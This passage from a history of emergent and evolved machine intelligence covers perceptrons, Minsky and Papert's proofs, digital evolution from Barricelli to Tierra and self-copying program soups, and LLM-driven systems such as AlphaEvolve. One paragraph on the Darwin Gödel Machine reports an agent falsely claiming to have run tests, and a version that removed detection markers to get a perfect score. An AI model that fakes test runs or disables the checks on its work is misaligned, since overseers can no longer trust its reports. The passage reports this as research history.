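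A simple perceptron has an artificial retina of *sensory units*, which come on when light falls on them. Each *association unit* receives signals from a number of sensory units scattered at random over the retina. Some of these signals excite it and others inhibit it, and it fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches a threshold. An association unit with a threshold of 2, for example, fires if it receives four exciting signals and two inhibiting ones. *Response units* add up the output of the association units and give the machine's answer. The random connections from the retina never change, and learning alters only how strongly each association unit acts on the responses.

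In the 1958 paper, association units grew stronger when they were active. A picture first produced a response at random, but the units active at the time were strengthened, which made the same response more likely the next time. A perceptron could therefore form habits without a teacher. However, two pictures that lit many of the same sensors also activated many of the same association units, so they tended to get the same response. Rosenblatt acknowledged that the simple version therefore grouped pictures by shared area, not by outline. It would be more likely to give the same response to a square and a circle in the same place than to two squares in opposite corners.

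The machine can learn the categories that people use only if a trainer tells it when it is wrong. Suppose a square activates association units 1 and 2, and a circle activates units 2 and 3. The machine answers "square" if the weights of the active units add up to more than zero, and "circle" otherwise. When it wrongly answers "circle", the trainer adds 1 to the weight of each active unit, and when it wrongly answers "square", the trainer subtracts 1 from each. The trainer leaves the weights unchanged after a correct answer.

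All three weights start at 0. The square gives a total of 0, so the machine wrongly answers "circle", and the correction makes the weights 1, 1 and 0. The circle then gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the machine wrongly answers "square", and subtracting 1 from the weights of units 2 and 3 leaves 1, 0 and −1. The square now gives 1 and the circle gives −1, so both answers are right and learning stops. Unit 2, which responds to both shapes and so cannot help to distinguish them, ends with a weight of 0.

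According to the *perceptron convergence theorem*, this procedure always succeeds if success is possible. Suppose some set of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, puts every picture on the correct side of zero by at least *g*. Let *R*² be the largest number of association units that any picture activates. Then a machine that starts with all its weights at zero needs at most *R*²/*g*² corrections.

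The proof sets a lower and an upper limit on the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Each correction moves the weights at least *g* further in the direction of the ideal weights, so after *k* corrections the length is at least *kg*. The machine corrects its weights only after they give a wrong answer, so each correction adds at most *R*² to the squared length, and after *k* corrections the length is at most *R*√*k*. Both limits can hold only if *k* is no greater than *R*²/*g*². In the example, *R*² is 2, the ideal weights are 0.71, 0 and −0.71, and the margin *g* is 0.71. The limit is therefore 2/0.5 = 4 corrections, and the machine needed two.

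Rosenblatt's group worked on the theorem for several years, and KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron* notes that the mathematician Albert Novikoff published a tighter proof in 1962. The theorem was an advance on Turing, who had no method of training a network. But it doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist. That depends on whether the random connections happen to produce association units that respond differently to the things the machine has to distinguish. The theorem also doesn't guarantee correct answers for pictures the machine has not seen.

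### The press conference of July 1958

The Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to reporters on 7 July 1958, at the US Weather Bureau in Washington. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* lists this as the first public demonstration. Because Rosenblatt had not yet built a perceptron, he simulated one on an IBM 704 computer. The simulated perceptron processed cards with squares on the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it began to give different outputs for the two kinds. This is about the easiest task for a machine that sorts by overlap, because squares on opposite sides light different sensors.

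The *New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as *The machine that learned too early* (2026) recounts. A second article, on 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

The claims came from the Navy and from Rosenblatt, not from journalists. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. In the *Times* report he had said this was possible "in principle", so he was claiming that the laws of nature allow it, without giving a date. That summer Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that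 they were about to witness the birth of a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control".

He went on to build the Mark I Perceptron, which had a retina of 400 light sensors and motors that turned dials to adjust the weights. *The machine that learned too early* reports that the Perceptron distinguished squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy, and learned to tell the letters X and E apart without error after 20 training examples. These were good results for the time, but they came from human training and provided no evidence about walking, reproduction or consciousness.

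When Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in London later in 1958, he said that the homeostat was the only earlier machine capable of improving spontaneously. In a reply quoted by Copeland and Proudfoot, the British management scientist Stafford Beer complained of "tendencies to exaggerated claims" and reminded Rosenblatt of the machines of the British researcher Albert Uttley. Rosenblatt later gave Uttley generous credit. His technical writing was also more careful than his publicity. Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and admitted that it was incomplete. He wanted to use it to find the physical conditions under which psychological properties emerge.

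### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), the MIT researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked which distinctions a perceptron could learn, no matter how long it was trained. Two of their main examples were parity and connectedness.

Parity means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. With two points this is XOR, and a machine that only adds up the weights of the lit points cannot compute it. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b*, and the machine answers "odd" when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. With neither point lit, the total is 0 and the answer should be "even", so *t* cannot be negative. With one point lit, the answer should be "odd", so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine wrongly answers "odd" when both points are lit.

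Rosenblatt's perceptron could compute XOR, although many popular accounts say that perceptrons can't. It could do so if one of its association units happened to fire only when both points were lit, since that unit could have a weight of −2 while each point had a weight of 1. Minsky and Papert's result is more general and more damaging. They proved that to compute parity, at least one association unit must be connected to *every* point on the retina. Without such a unit, no amount of training will help. On the Mark I, the unit would need connections to all 400 sensors.

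A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. In one example, three long horizontal lines lie one above another, and a short vertical stroke at each end joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the strokes go to different lines, but if both go to the same line, the remaining line is separate. Deciding whether the figure is connected is therefore the XOR problem again, with the two strokes as inputs. If each association unit sees only a small patch, none sees both ends, so the effects of moving the two strokes add together. When both strokes go up, the figure is in two pieces. Moving either stroke down connects it, so either move alone must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both must then raise the total further still, so the machine answers "connected" when the figure is again in two pieces.

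Minsky and Papert also showed that scattering each unit's connections across the retina does not solve the problem. However many points each unit is connected to, the machine fails if the retina is large enough. People have some trouble judging connectedness too. The book's cover showed two spirals that a reader has to trace to find out which is in one piece. But a person can trace them one stretch at a time, while a simple perceptron has to produce its output in a single step.

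These proofs apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. A network with a trainable middle layer can learn the detectors it needs. For XOR, one middle unit could learn to detect when at least one input is on and another when both are on, and the output could subtract the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this but judged that the extension to more layers would prove "sterile". They offered this judgment as an unproven intuition for others to test.

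Researchers were already trying to train such networks. *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963*, the proceedings of a Navy-sponsored symposium edited by James Garvey, includes a paper on multi-layer learning networks. It was difficult to work out which of the middle units had caused a wrong answer. Each unit was either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the output, and gradient descent had no slope to follow. A practical training method did not become widely known until 1986.

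### Why interest collapsed

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who wrote the main history of the episode, disputes the usual story that *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks by proving that they could not work. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds up the rest. He describes separately how the work ended in three groups. Before *Perceptrons* appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to adaptive filters for electrical signals, and the Stanford Research Institute had turned to the robot Shakey, which planned its actions by manipulating symbols. Rosenblatt took up experiments on memory in rats and died in 1971.

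Symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, was the main competitor. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the story of a decisive refutation became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with its own authorities and control over resources. The argument relies on a distinction that Olazaran shares with the sociologist Trevor Pinch. As Triple Ampersand (2020) explains it, a proof settles the matter in the "official-history mode", while specialists in the "research-area mode" go on disagreeing about what the proof implies. Olazaran points out that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

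Money was part of the rivalry between neural network research and symbolic AI. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites Olazaran's quotation of Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research director, who said the Navy's support for Rosenblatt was small compared with what the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave to symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), an essay reproduced on the website Daily Papert, Papert retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had been given a part. He denied that he and Minsky had meant to destroy neural network research, but admitted that he had felt some hostility towards it and had thought money was being wasted on it.

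Funding and institutional power explain why so few people kept working on the problem, and probably why so many believed that Minsky and Papert had proved more than they had. But even the researchers who had money failed to train networks with several layers, because nobody had a good method. Rosenblatt's promises had also made modest results look like failure.

### What random wiring could and could not supply

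The hope that random connections would produce useful order by themselves failed. A retina with 400 sensors has 79,800 possible pairs, so an association unit with two random connections has a 1 in 79,800 chance of linking the particular pair that a task requires. For a unit with three connections and a particular set of three sensors, the chance is about 1 in 10.6 million. Adding more units helps with simple tasks, but the number needed soon becomes absurdly large, which is another form of Ashby's problem. Even the untrained perceptron did sort pictures by itself, but nothing ensured that its categories would be useful.

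Learning by adjustment survived. It works because small corrections let a network keep its partial successes, and later researchers extended it to the middle layers that Rosenblatt had left to chance. The resulting intelligences are grown, but people intended to create them. Engineers still give a network random weights before training, because units that began with identical connections would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things.

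## Programs left to evolve, 1953–2026

Evolution is the only process known to have produced intelligence without a designer, so an obvious way to produce it in a machine is to run evolution on a computer. Butler's machines needed people to copy them, but a computer can copy a program thousands of times a second.

### Barricelli's numbers

The theoretical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli made the first attempt in the spring of 1953. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, the mathematician John von Neumann had invited him to Princeton, where he used the computer von Neumann had built. He published the results in Italian in 1954, in a paper translated in 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*.

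Barricelli was testing a theory that genes had once been independent organisms, which joined together because they did better that way. He thought that copying, mutation and selection were not enough to produce anything complicated. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he pointed out that numbers that only copy themselves and mutate will remain plain numbers however long the process runs. He therefore wrote rules under which a number could reproduce only with the help of a different number.

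His world was a row of 512 squares, each empty or holding a number. In each generation a number *n* moves *n* squares, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If it lands on a square that held a different number *m* in the previous generation, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started. Suppose there is a 3 in square 10 and a 1 in square 13. The 3 moves to square 13, where the 1 was, so another 3 appears in square 11, one square from where the first 3 started. The 1 moves to square 14, which was empty, so it makes no copy. When two different numbers land on the same square, a further rule either leaves the square empty or puts a new number there, a mutation.

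Within a few generations the numbers settled into patterns, such as 5, −3, 1, −3, 0, −3, 1, 0, that reproduced as a unit. Some patterns repaired themselves after Barricelli deleted some of their numbers, as long as other damaged copies lay nearby. Others were parasites, which died out alone but multiplied beside a host and destroyed it. To test whether the patterns had improved, he put one from generation 5,000 next to one of the same type from generation 1,800. The later pattern took over the whole row within 24 generations.

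Reaching generation 5,000 was hard because one primitive pattern usually filled the row within a few hundred generations. The collisions that caused mutations then stopped, and so did evolution. Barricelli kept it going by applying different mutation rules in different parts of the row and by exchanging segments between parallel worlds every 200 or 500 generations. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked, and said that it would probably fail with other combinations of rules. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues later rebuilt some of his experiments. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) lists among his findings that worlds with a single rule produced organisms but not *open-ended evolution*, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms.

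Barricelli nevertheless predicted that such organisms, given enough room and time, might develop organs "with any degree of sophistication" useful to them, unless their world itself imposed some severe limitation. That exception makes the prediction very hard to refute, because anyone can blame a stalled experiment on a limitation of its world.

Barricelli's organisms were good only at occupying squares. To get them to do something else, he had them play a simple board game called TacTix when two competed for the same place, using their numbers as instructions for choosing moves. The winner reproduced, and over the generations the play improved. Ashford and colleagues think this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation, the use of evolution to solve problems. Barricelli grew the skill by making reproduction depend on winning, but nobody wrote the strategies.

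### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, was more directly interested in intelligence. He was trying to make a computer improve its own programs, and The Harvard Crimson quoted his reason in January 1958. For machines to translate languages or practise a profession, he said, people must either reduce these activities to an exact science or develop machines that can do things "without being told precisely how".

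Friedberg simulated a small computer, Herman, on an IBM 704. A Herman program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each. Every possible string of 14 bits was a valid instruction, so Herman could run any instruction that a random change produced. A second program, the Teacher, gave Herman an input and checked the answer. A third, the Learner, kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 places and raised a candidate's score when a program containing it succeeded. The Learner favoured candidates with high scores and occasionally replaced a candidate with a random instruction.

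The tasks were tiny, such as copying one bit from one place to another, but Herman made several hundred thousand errors before it first succeeded at one of them. In the abstract of his paper, Friedberg called this "limited success". In a second paper, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg and his colleagues Dunham and North tried various improvements. They compared machines that scored instructions with machines that did not, and concluded that scoring could help.

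In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky reported that Herman had taken about a thousand times longer than a method that wrote whole programs at random and tested each one. Even with all the improvements and some useful instructions supplied in advance, Herman was still slightly worse than chance. Minsky suspected that the improvements helped only because they made the search more random. He argued that a learning method should beat chance before anyone credits it with learning.

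### Why random changes to code rarely help

A small change to a perceptron's weights usually makes its answers slightly better or worse, but a small change to code tends to either have no effect or cause the program to fail. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by looking at each number in turn and storing it if it is greater than the one already stored. Changing "greater" to "less" makes the program find the smallest number, and changing where it stores the result may leave it with no answer.

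Most changes to a working program do harm, and a program one instruction away from working usually scores no better than gibberish, so selection does not favor it. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American desert. A climber on the surrounding plain cannot find the hill by following the slope, because the ground is level until the cliff.

Herman's scores could not solve this problem because the value of an instruction depends on the others. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if an earlier one has computed it. An instruction that does nothing may still get a high score because it happened to be present when the program succeeded.

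The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the task, as one would expect from Ashby's argument about keeping partial successes. If a program needs two parts, each with a 1 in 300,000 chance of turning up in a trial, finding both at once takes about 90 billion trials on average. If selection can keep the first part while the search for the second continues, the average falls to about 600,000.

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer in San Diego, avoided the worst of this by evolving finite-state machines, which are less fragile than code. He, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described their experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966). A finite-state machine has a few internal states and a table that gives an output and the next state for each pairing of state and incoming symbol. A mutation could add or remove a state, change the starting state, or change one entry in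 the table, and the result was always a working machine. The machines had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, so they could earn partial credit for predicting some of the symbols.

The machines did well on simple repeating sequences. When the sequence showed which whole numbers are prime, and extra states carried a small penalty, the machines eventually shrank to a single state that always predicted "not prime". This prediction scored well without any test of divisibility, because only 168 of the first 1,000 whole numbers are prime and it is right for the other 83%.

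### Tierra

The idea that programs might evolve without a task returned in September 1987, when the computer scientist Christopher Langton held a workshop on "artificial life" at Los Alamos in New Mexico. About 160 scientists came, and about 340 people attended the second conference in February 1990 (Yaeger, 1990, *Artificial Life II Conference Report*). Langton defined the subject as the study of synthetic systems that behave like natural living ones. He assumed that life depends more on how matter is organised than on the matter itself. If so, a program could literally be alive, and might evolve as animals had.

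At the 1990 conference the physicist Steen Rasmussen described a computer memory filled with random instructions, in which he had never managed to evolve self-sustaining organisms. Tom Ray, an ecologist who had studied the Costa Rican rainforest, instead wrote the first organism by hand and released it in a simulated computer called Tierra in January 1990.

Ray designed the computer to make code less fragile. It had only 32 instructions, and its jumps did not use numbered addresses. In an ordinary program, inserting one instruction shifts everything after it, so a jump to address 40 lands in the wrong place. A Tierran jump searches nearby for a matching pattern of markers, so it still works after the code shifts. Ray took the idea from biological molecules, which find one another by their complementary shapes.

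The ancestor was 80 instructions long. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and released the copy as a new organism with its own share of processor time. When the memory, which held 60,000 instructions, was nearly full, a routine that Ray called the reaper removed the oldest organisms. Organisms that made errors were removed sooner. Tierra also flipped bits at random and introduced mistakes into the copying.

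Soon Ray found parasites, organisms of only 45 instructions that had lost the section that does the copying and could not reproduce alone. Because a jump instruction searches beyond the organism's own boundaries, a parasite could find a neighbour's copying section and run it. Parasites left the host's code intact, but they competed with the host for space and copied themselves faster because they were shorter. When parasites became common, hosts became scarce and the parasites declined in turn.

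Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved that the parasites could not use, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that got round the defence. An 80-instruction "hyper-parasite" took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite used its copying section, the processor never returned to the parasite's own code and kept producing copies of the hyper-parasite. With the parasites gone, organisms of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by jumping into one another's code. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions evolved that sat between the cooperating organisms and caught their jumps.

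Ray had planned none of these strategies, and they are probably the best early evidence that selection among programs can produce something their maker did not foresee. They are still far from intelligence, and most are simpler than the ancestor. The shortest organism that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions and reproduced nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. Tierra rewarded only copying, and a shorter organism has less to copy.

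After the early burst, further runs mostly produced variations on the same themes. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), the philosopher Mark Bedau, with Emile Snyder and Norman Packard, devised a way to measure this levelling off. Reasoning that useful novelties last, they tracked how long each new component persisted in a population and added up the results over time. The total kept rising in the fossil record but not in Echo, a simulated ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland.

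### What happens when people choose the goal

Avida, a successor to Tierra, also begins with a hand-written organism, but it rewards programs for more than copying, giving extra running time to those that carry out logical operations on numbers. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003) to evolve a program for EQU, an operation that reports where two strings of bits agree. The shortest version they knew of needed 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, such as AND and OR, but in none of 50 when they rewarded EQU alone.

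The simpler operations are useful parts of the harder one, so rewarding them let selection build up to it in stages. Lenski and his colleagues had chosen which operations to reward. Their result supports the claim that evolution can build complicated programs, but weakens the hope that it will do so whatever the environment rewards.

Danny Hillis found a way for the environment to supply some of the challenge. He worked on sorting networks, which are fixed lists of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers on two wires and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any 16 numbers with as few exchanges as possible. The best design known in 1962 used 65 exchanges, and Milton Green reduced this to 60 in 1969.

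In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Hillis bred sorting networks on a parallel computer with tens of thousands of processors. He gave them the first 32 exchanges of the best human designs and let evolution choose the rest. The task suited the method because any list of exchanges is a valid network, and networks can be ranked by how many tests they sort. But the population kept settling on networks that sorted nearly every test and that no small change could improve. The best of them had 65 exchanges.

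Hillis then let the test cases evolve too. A set of tests did well when the networks failed to sort it, so when many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it soon spread, and networks with the weakness stopped doing well. The best network now had 61 exchanges, only one more than Green's, the best human design. Hillis had supplied half of that kind of design in advance, and the goal was one that a computer could check exactly.

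### What the researchers promised

The physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin made the movement's best-known forecast in an essay, *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, written around 1990. They expected a new class of organisms within 50 to 100 years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else, and they would be alive "under any reasonable definition of the word". That window closes between about 2040 and 2090, so the forecast has not failed. It is hard to score because Farmer and Belin left the reader to decide what life requires beyond reproducing and evolving. If it requires nothing more, Ray's ancestor program and its descendants already qualified in 1990.

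In the mid-1990s Ray proposed a "biodiversity reserve" for digital organisms, a version of Tierra that would run in the background on thousands of computers connected by the internet. He reasoned that Tierra had stalled because its world was small and uniform. On the internet, processor time would be plentiful where people were asleep and scarce where they were working, so organisms that could sense this and migrate would do better. Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago. People could then domesticate the useful organisms, as their ancestors had domesticated wheat.

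His network had at most a couple of hundred machines. He started it with an organism that had two kinds of "cell", one that gathered information about other machines and one that reproduced. Evolution preserved this division of labour and adjusted how the organisms moved, but it produced no burst of new cell types. The experiment was far smaller than planned, so it doesn't rule out success on a larger scale, but it does count against the idea that a more varied world would be enough by itself.

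Hugo de Garis, who like Ray worked at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, promised an artificial brain. His project began in 1993 and aimed to evolve a network of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Special hardware would evolve small modules in about a second each, and human "brain architects" would decide what each module should do and how to connect them. The target later fell to about 75 million neurons, which were to control a robot kitten. De Garis moved to a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001, and the robot never received its artificial brain. He had specified a mechanism, a number and a date, so his prediction is one of the few in this history that clearly failed. Faster hardware alone would not have been enough, because nobody knew how to specify tens of thousands of modules that would together form a brain.

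The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied why such hopes seemed reasonable to the people who held them. For *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he did fieldwork in the 1990s among artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Many of them spoke of their simulations as worlds or universes and, half jokingly, of themselves as the gods of those worlds. Helmreich traced this language to science fiction and to Jewish and Christian creation stories, which were still familiar to researchers who had given up religion.

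Helmreich's most important observation is that the reasoning was circular. Biologists had described genes as a code or program since the middle of the twentieth century. Anyone who takes that description literally will readily conclude that a program that copies itself has genes and is therefore alive. But the comparison began as a way to describe cells in terms of computers, so it is not independent evidence that computers can contain life. Helmreich's account explains the researchers' confidence but does not show that they were wrong, and they did produce the parasites and the sorting networks.

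### The cost of repeating evolution

Perhaps these experiments were too small. Evolution had a planet and several billion years, while Tierra had room for fewer than a thousand copies of its original program at a time. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the part of evolution that matters for intelligence.

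They left out everything before nervous systems, because engineers do not need to reinvent the cell. That leaves less than a billion years of evolution. They assumed that testing a nervous system means simulating it, so they counted neurons instead of animals. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, and if each has about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, as a fruit fly does, the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals.

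A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at natural speed would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to work a billion times faster, at 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom arrived at a range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> by using cruder and more detailed models of the neuron.

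El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings in 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Matching the middle figure of 10<sup>37</sup> would take over five billion billion of them. Computers had been getting ten times more powerful for the same money about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply their power by about 10<sup>15</sup>, which would still be too little by a factor of several thousand.

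The estimate could be too high or too low. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to disease, so engineers who selected only for intelligence could need far less computation. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which would have to be complex enough for intelligence to be useful.

A deeper problem is that even this much computation might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom argued that the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show that a process of the same size would probably produce it again, because observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Suppose there are 10<sup>22</sup> suitable planets. Intelligence might evolve on one in ten of them, or on only one in 10<sup>20</sup>, which would leave about a hundred planets with observers. In either case, every observer would find a successful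 history, so we cannot tell from our own history which rate is correct. At the lower rate, a computer that repeated the whole process would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence. On one view, a person should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist, which would support the assumption that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom examined the rival views without choosing one.

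They found better evidence in animals that are not our ancestors. The line that led to octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when the common ancestor had at most a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses solve puzzles and learn from experience. Observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. This suggests that evolving problem-solving from a simple nervous system is not absurdly unlikely. It is no evidence of how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve in the first place, since octopuses may owe theirs to the same lucky event as we do. It is also only weak evidence about the final step to human intelligence, which has occurred only once.

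### Copying programs that nobody wrote

Barricelli's patterns formed spontaneously, but Tierra and Avida both began with an ancestor that a person had written. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google reported that self-copying programs regularly appear in a collection of random code and take it over. They used a programming language with ten instructions and a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. It did not score the programs.

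Little seemed to happen at first, then, often suddenly, a program that copied itself onto its partner would fill the soup. This happened within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so random starting material was not enough to explain it. Takeovers were about as frequent when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation, and they concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs interact and rewrite themselves.

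Two years later, members of the same group tested that conclusion and withdrew much of it. The 2024 experiments had detected copiers only after they took over, so they missed any that appeared and quickly died. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single copier. It runs a program through five rounds of copying with random partners and checks how many of its bytes survive. They could then count how many programs each method goes through before finding a copier.

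| How the programs were produced | Programs tested before the first copier, on average |
|---|---|
| All byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, with byte frequencies taken from the soup shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, with half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 also made common | 94,000 |

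Interaction is better than blind sampling at finding copiers, but sampling with slightly better odds is much better than either. The number 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so a copier that starts with it can write to the matching position in its partner. When Knierim and colleagues also prevented the soup from assembling long copied strings out of shorter ones, copiers still appeared but no longer took over. In this system, then, interaction is necessary for copiers to spread, but they can arise by chance without it.

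Chance can produce a self-copying program in this language because copying is easy in it. One success in 29 million is about as likely as getting three particular bytes right. The 2024 experiments also included SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Each spread rapidly when they put it in the soup, but no copier appeared on its own in billions of executions. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> strings of 25 bytes, so even if a great many of them could copy themselves, a random search would be unlikely to find one.

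Nobody designed these programs, which arose from a few simple rules. In one version, based on the instructions of a 1970s microprocessor, several kinds of self-copying program coexisted until more efficient ones replaced them. Like Ray's programs, they copy themselves and compete for space, but no one has seen them go on to do anything much more sophisticated. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can develop in such a system.

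### Letting a language model make the changes

Evolving programs finally became a useful method when researchers stopped making the changes at random. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score the results. A language model trained on a vast amount of human text and code reads some of the best programs so far and proposes an edit. The system runs and scores each edited program and keeps the promising ones for the next round.

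AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The earlier method of this general kind applies a 1969 shortcut by the mathematician Volker Strassen twice and needs 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise sit idle.

AlphaEvolve avoids the problem that defeated Friedberg by using a language model trained on code from millions of programmers, rather than by searching harder. Because of that training, the model's edits usually leave a program working and often serve a purpose, so selection can keep the better of several reasonable attempts. In effect, the edits tend to change a program's performance gradually, without the abrupt changes Minsky described.

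The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in a paper of the same name in May 2025, applies the method to itself. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and it creates new versions by rewriting its own code, for instance to add a better editing tool or a way to compare several attempts at a solution. The system tests each new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later versions can descend from any member of the archive, including mediocre ones, so a change that looks useless at first may still lead to a better agent. After 80 rounds with the same language model, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, had risen from 20% to 50%.

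Its makers chose the tests, and in one experiment their choice did not work as intended. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests on its code when it had not, so Zhang and her colleagues tried to evolve versions that did not do this. They scored each version by checking for special markers in the agent's record of its work. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check no longer detected the false claims, which remained.

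## Communication networks that were to wake up, 1964–2019

The prediction that a communication network would wake up requires only that engineers keep adding lines and switches until the network is large enough to begin thinking. It does not require a way to determine which programs multiply, which every experiment with evolving programs needed.

### The wired globe as a brain

People compared telegraph wires to nerves before the telephone existed. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851), Clifford Pyncheon tells a stranger on a train that electricity has made the world "a great nerve" and that the globe is "a vast head, a brain". Clifford has just fled the house where his cousin lies dead, and he is overexcited. The passage is not much of a forecast, because he is describing the telegraph of his own day.

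In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of lectures and essays, H. G. Wells proposed a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and copy onto microfilm for students everywhere. He hoped that a shared body of facts would help people live in peace. Wells imagined this brain as an institution whose editors would do the thinking, and which would exist only if somebody organised and paid for it.

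The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came closer to predicting that a network would think. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the year of his death, he argued that consciousness increases with the complexity of matter, from atoms through cells to animals with large brains. He believed humanity was forming a single thinking layer around the planet, the "noosphere".

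Teilhard's rule that complexity always brings consciousness implies that a large enough network must eventually be conscious. He took the rule from the history of life, but nervous systems became complex because they helped animals find food and avoid being eaten. A rainforest is extremely complex, and few people think it is more conscious than a monkey.

### Two thresholds from the 1940s and 1950s

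The mathematician John von Neumann made the idea of a complexity threshold respectable in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started by noting that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Yet animals have offspring as complicated as they are, and their distant descendants may be more complicated still.

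Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had three working parts and a tape. Part A builds any machine from a description, and part B copies descriptions. Part C makes A build the machine described on the tape, makes B copy the tape, and puts the copy into the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine reproduces itself. If the tape also describes an extra device, D, the offspring have D as well, and they pass on any accidental change to D's description. Machines too simple to contain A, B and C can make only simpler things, while machines complex enough to contain them can have equal or superior descendants.

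Von Neumann's threshold concerned reproduction, and he did not claim that a machine above it would think. In lectures the next year, he said that construction could become explosive above a critical size only "if properly arranged", so a heap of the same parts would do nothing.

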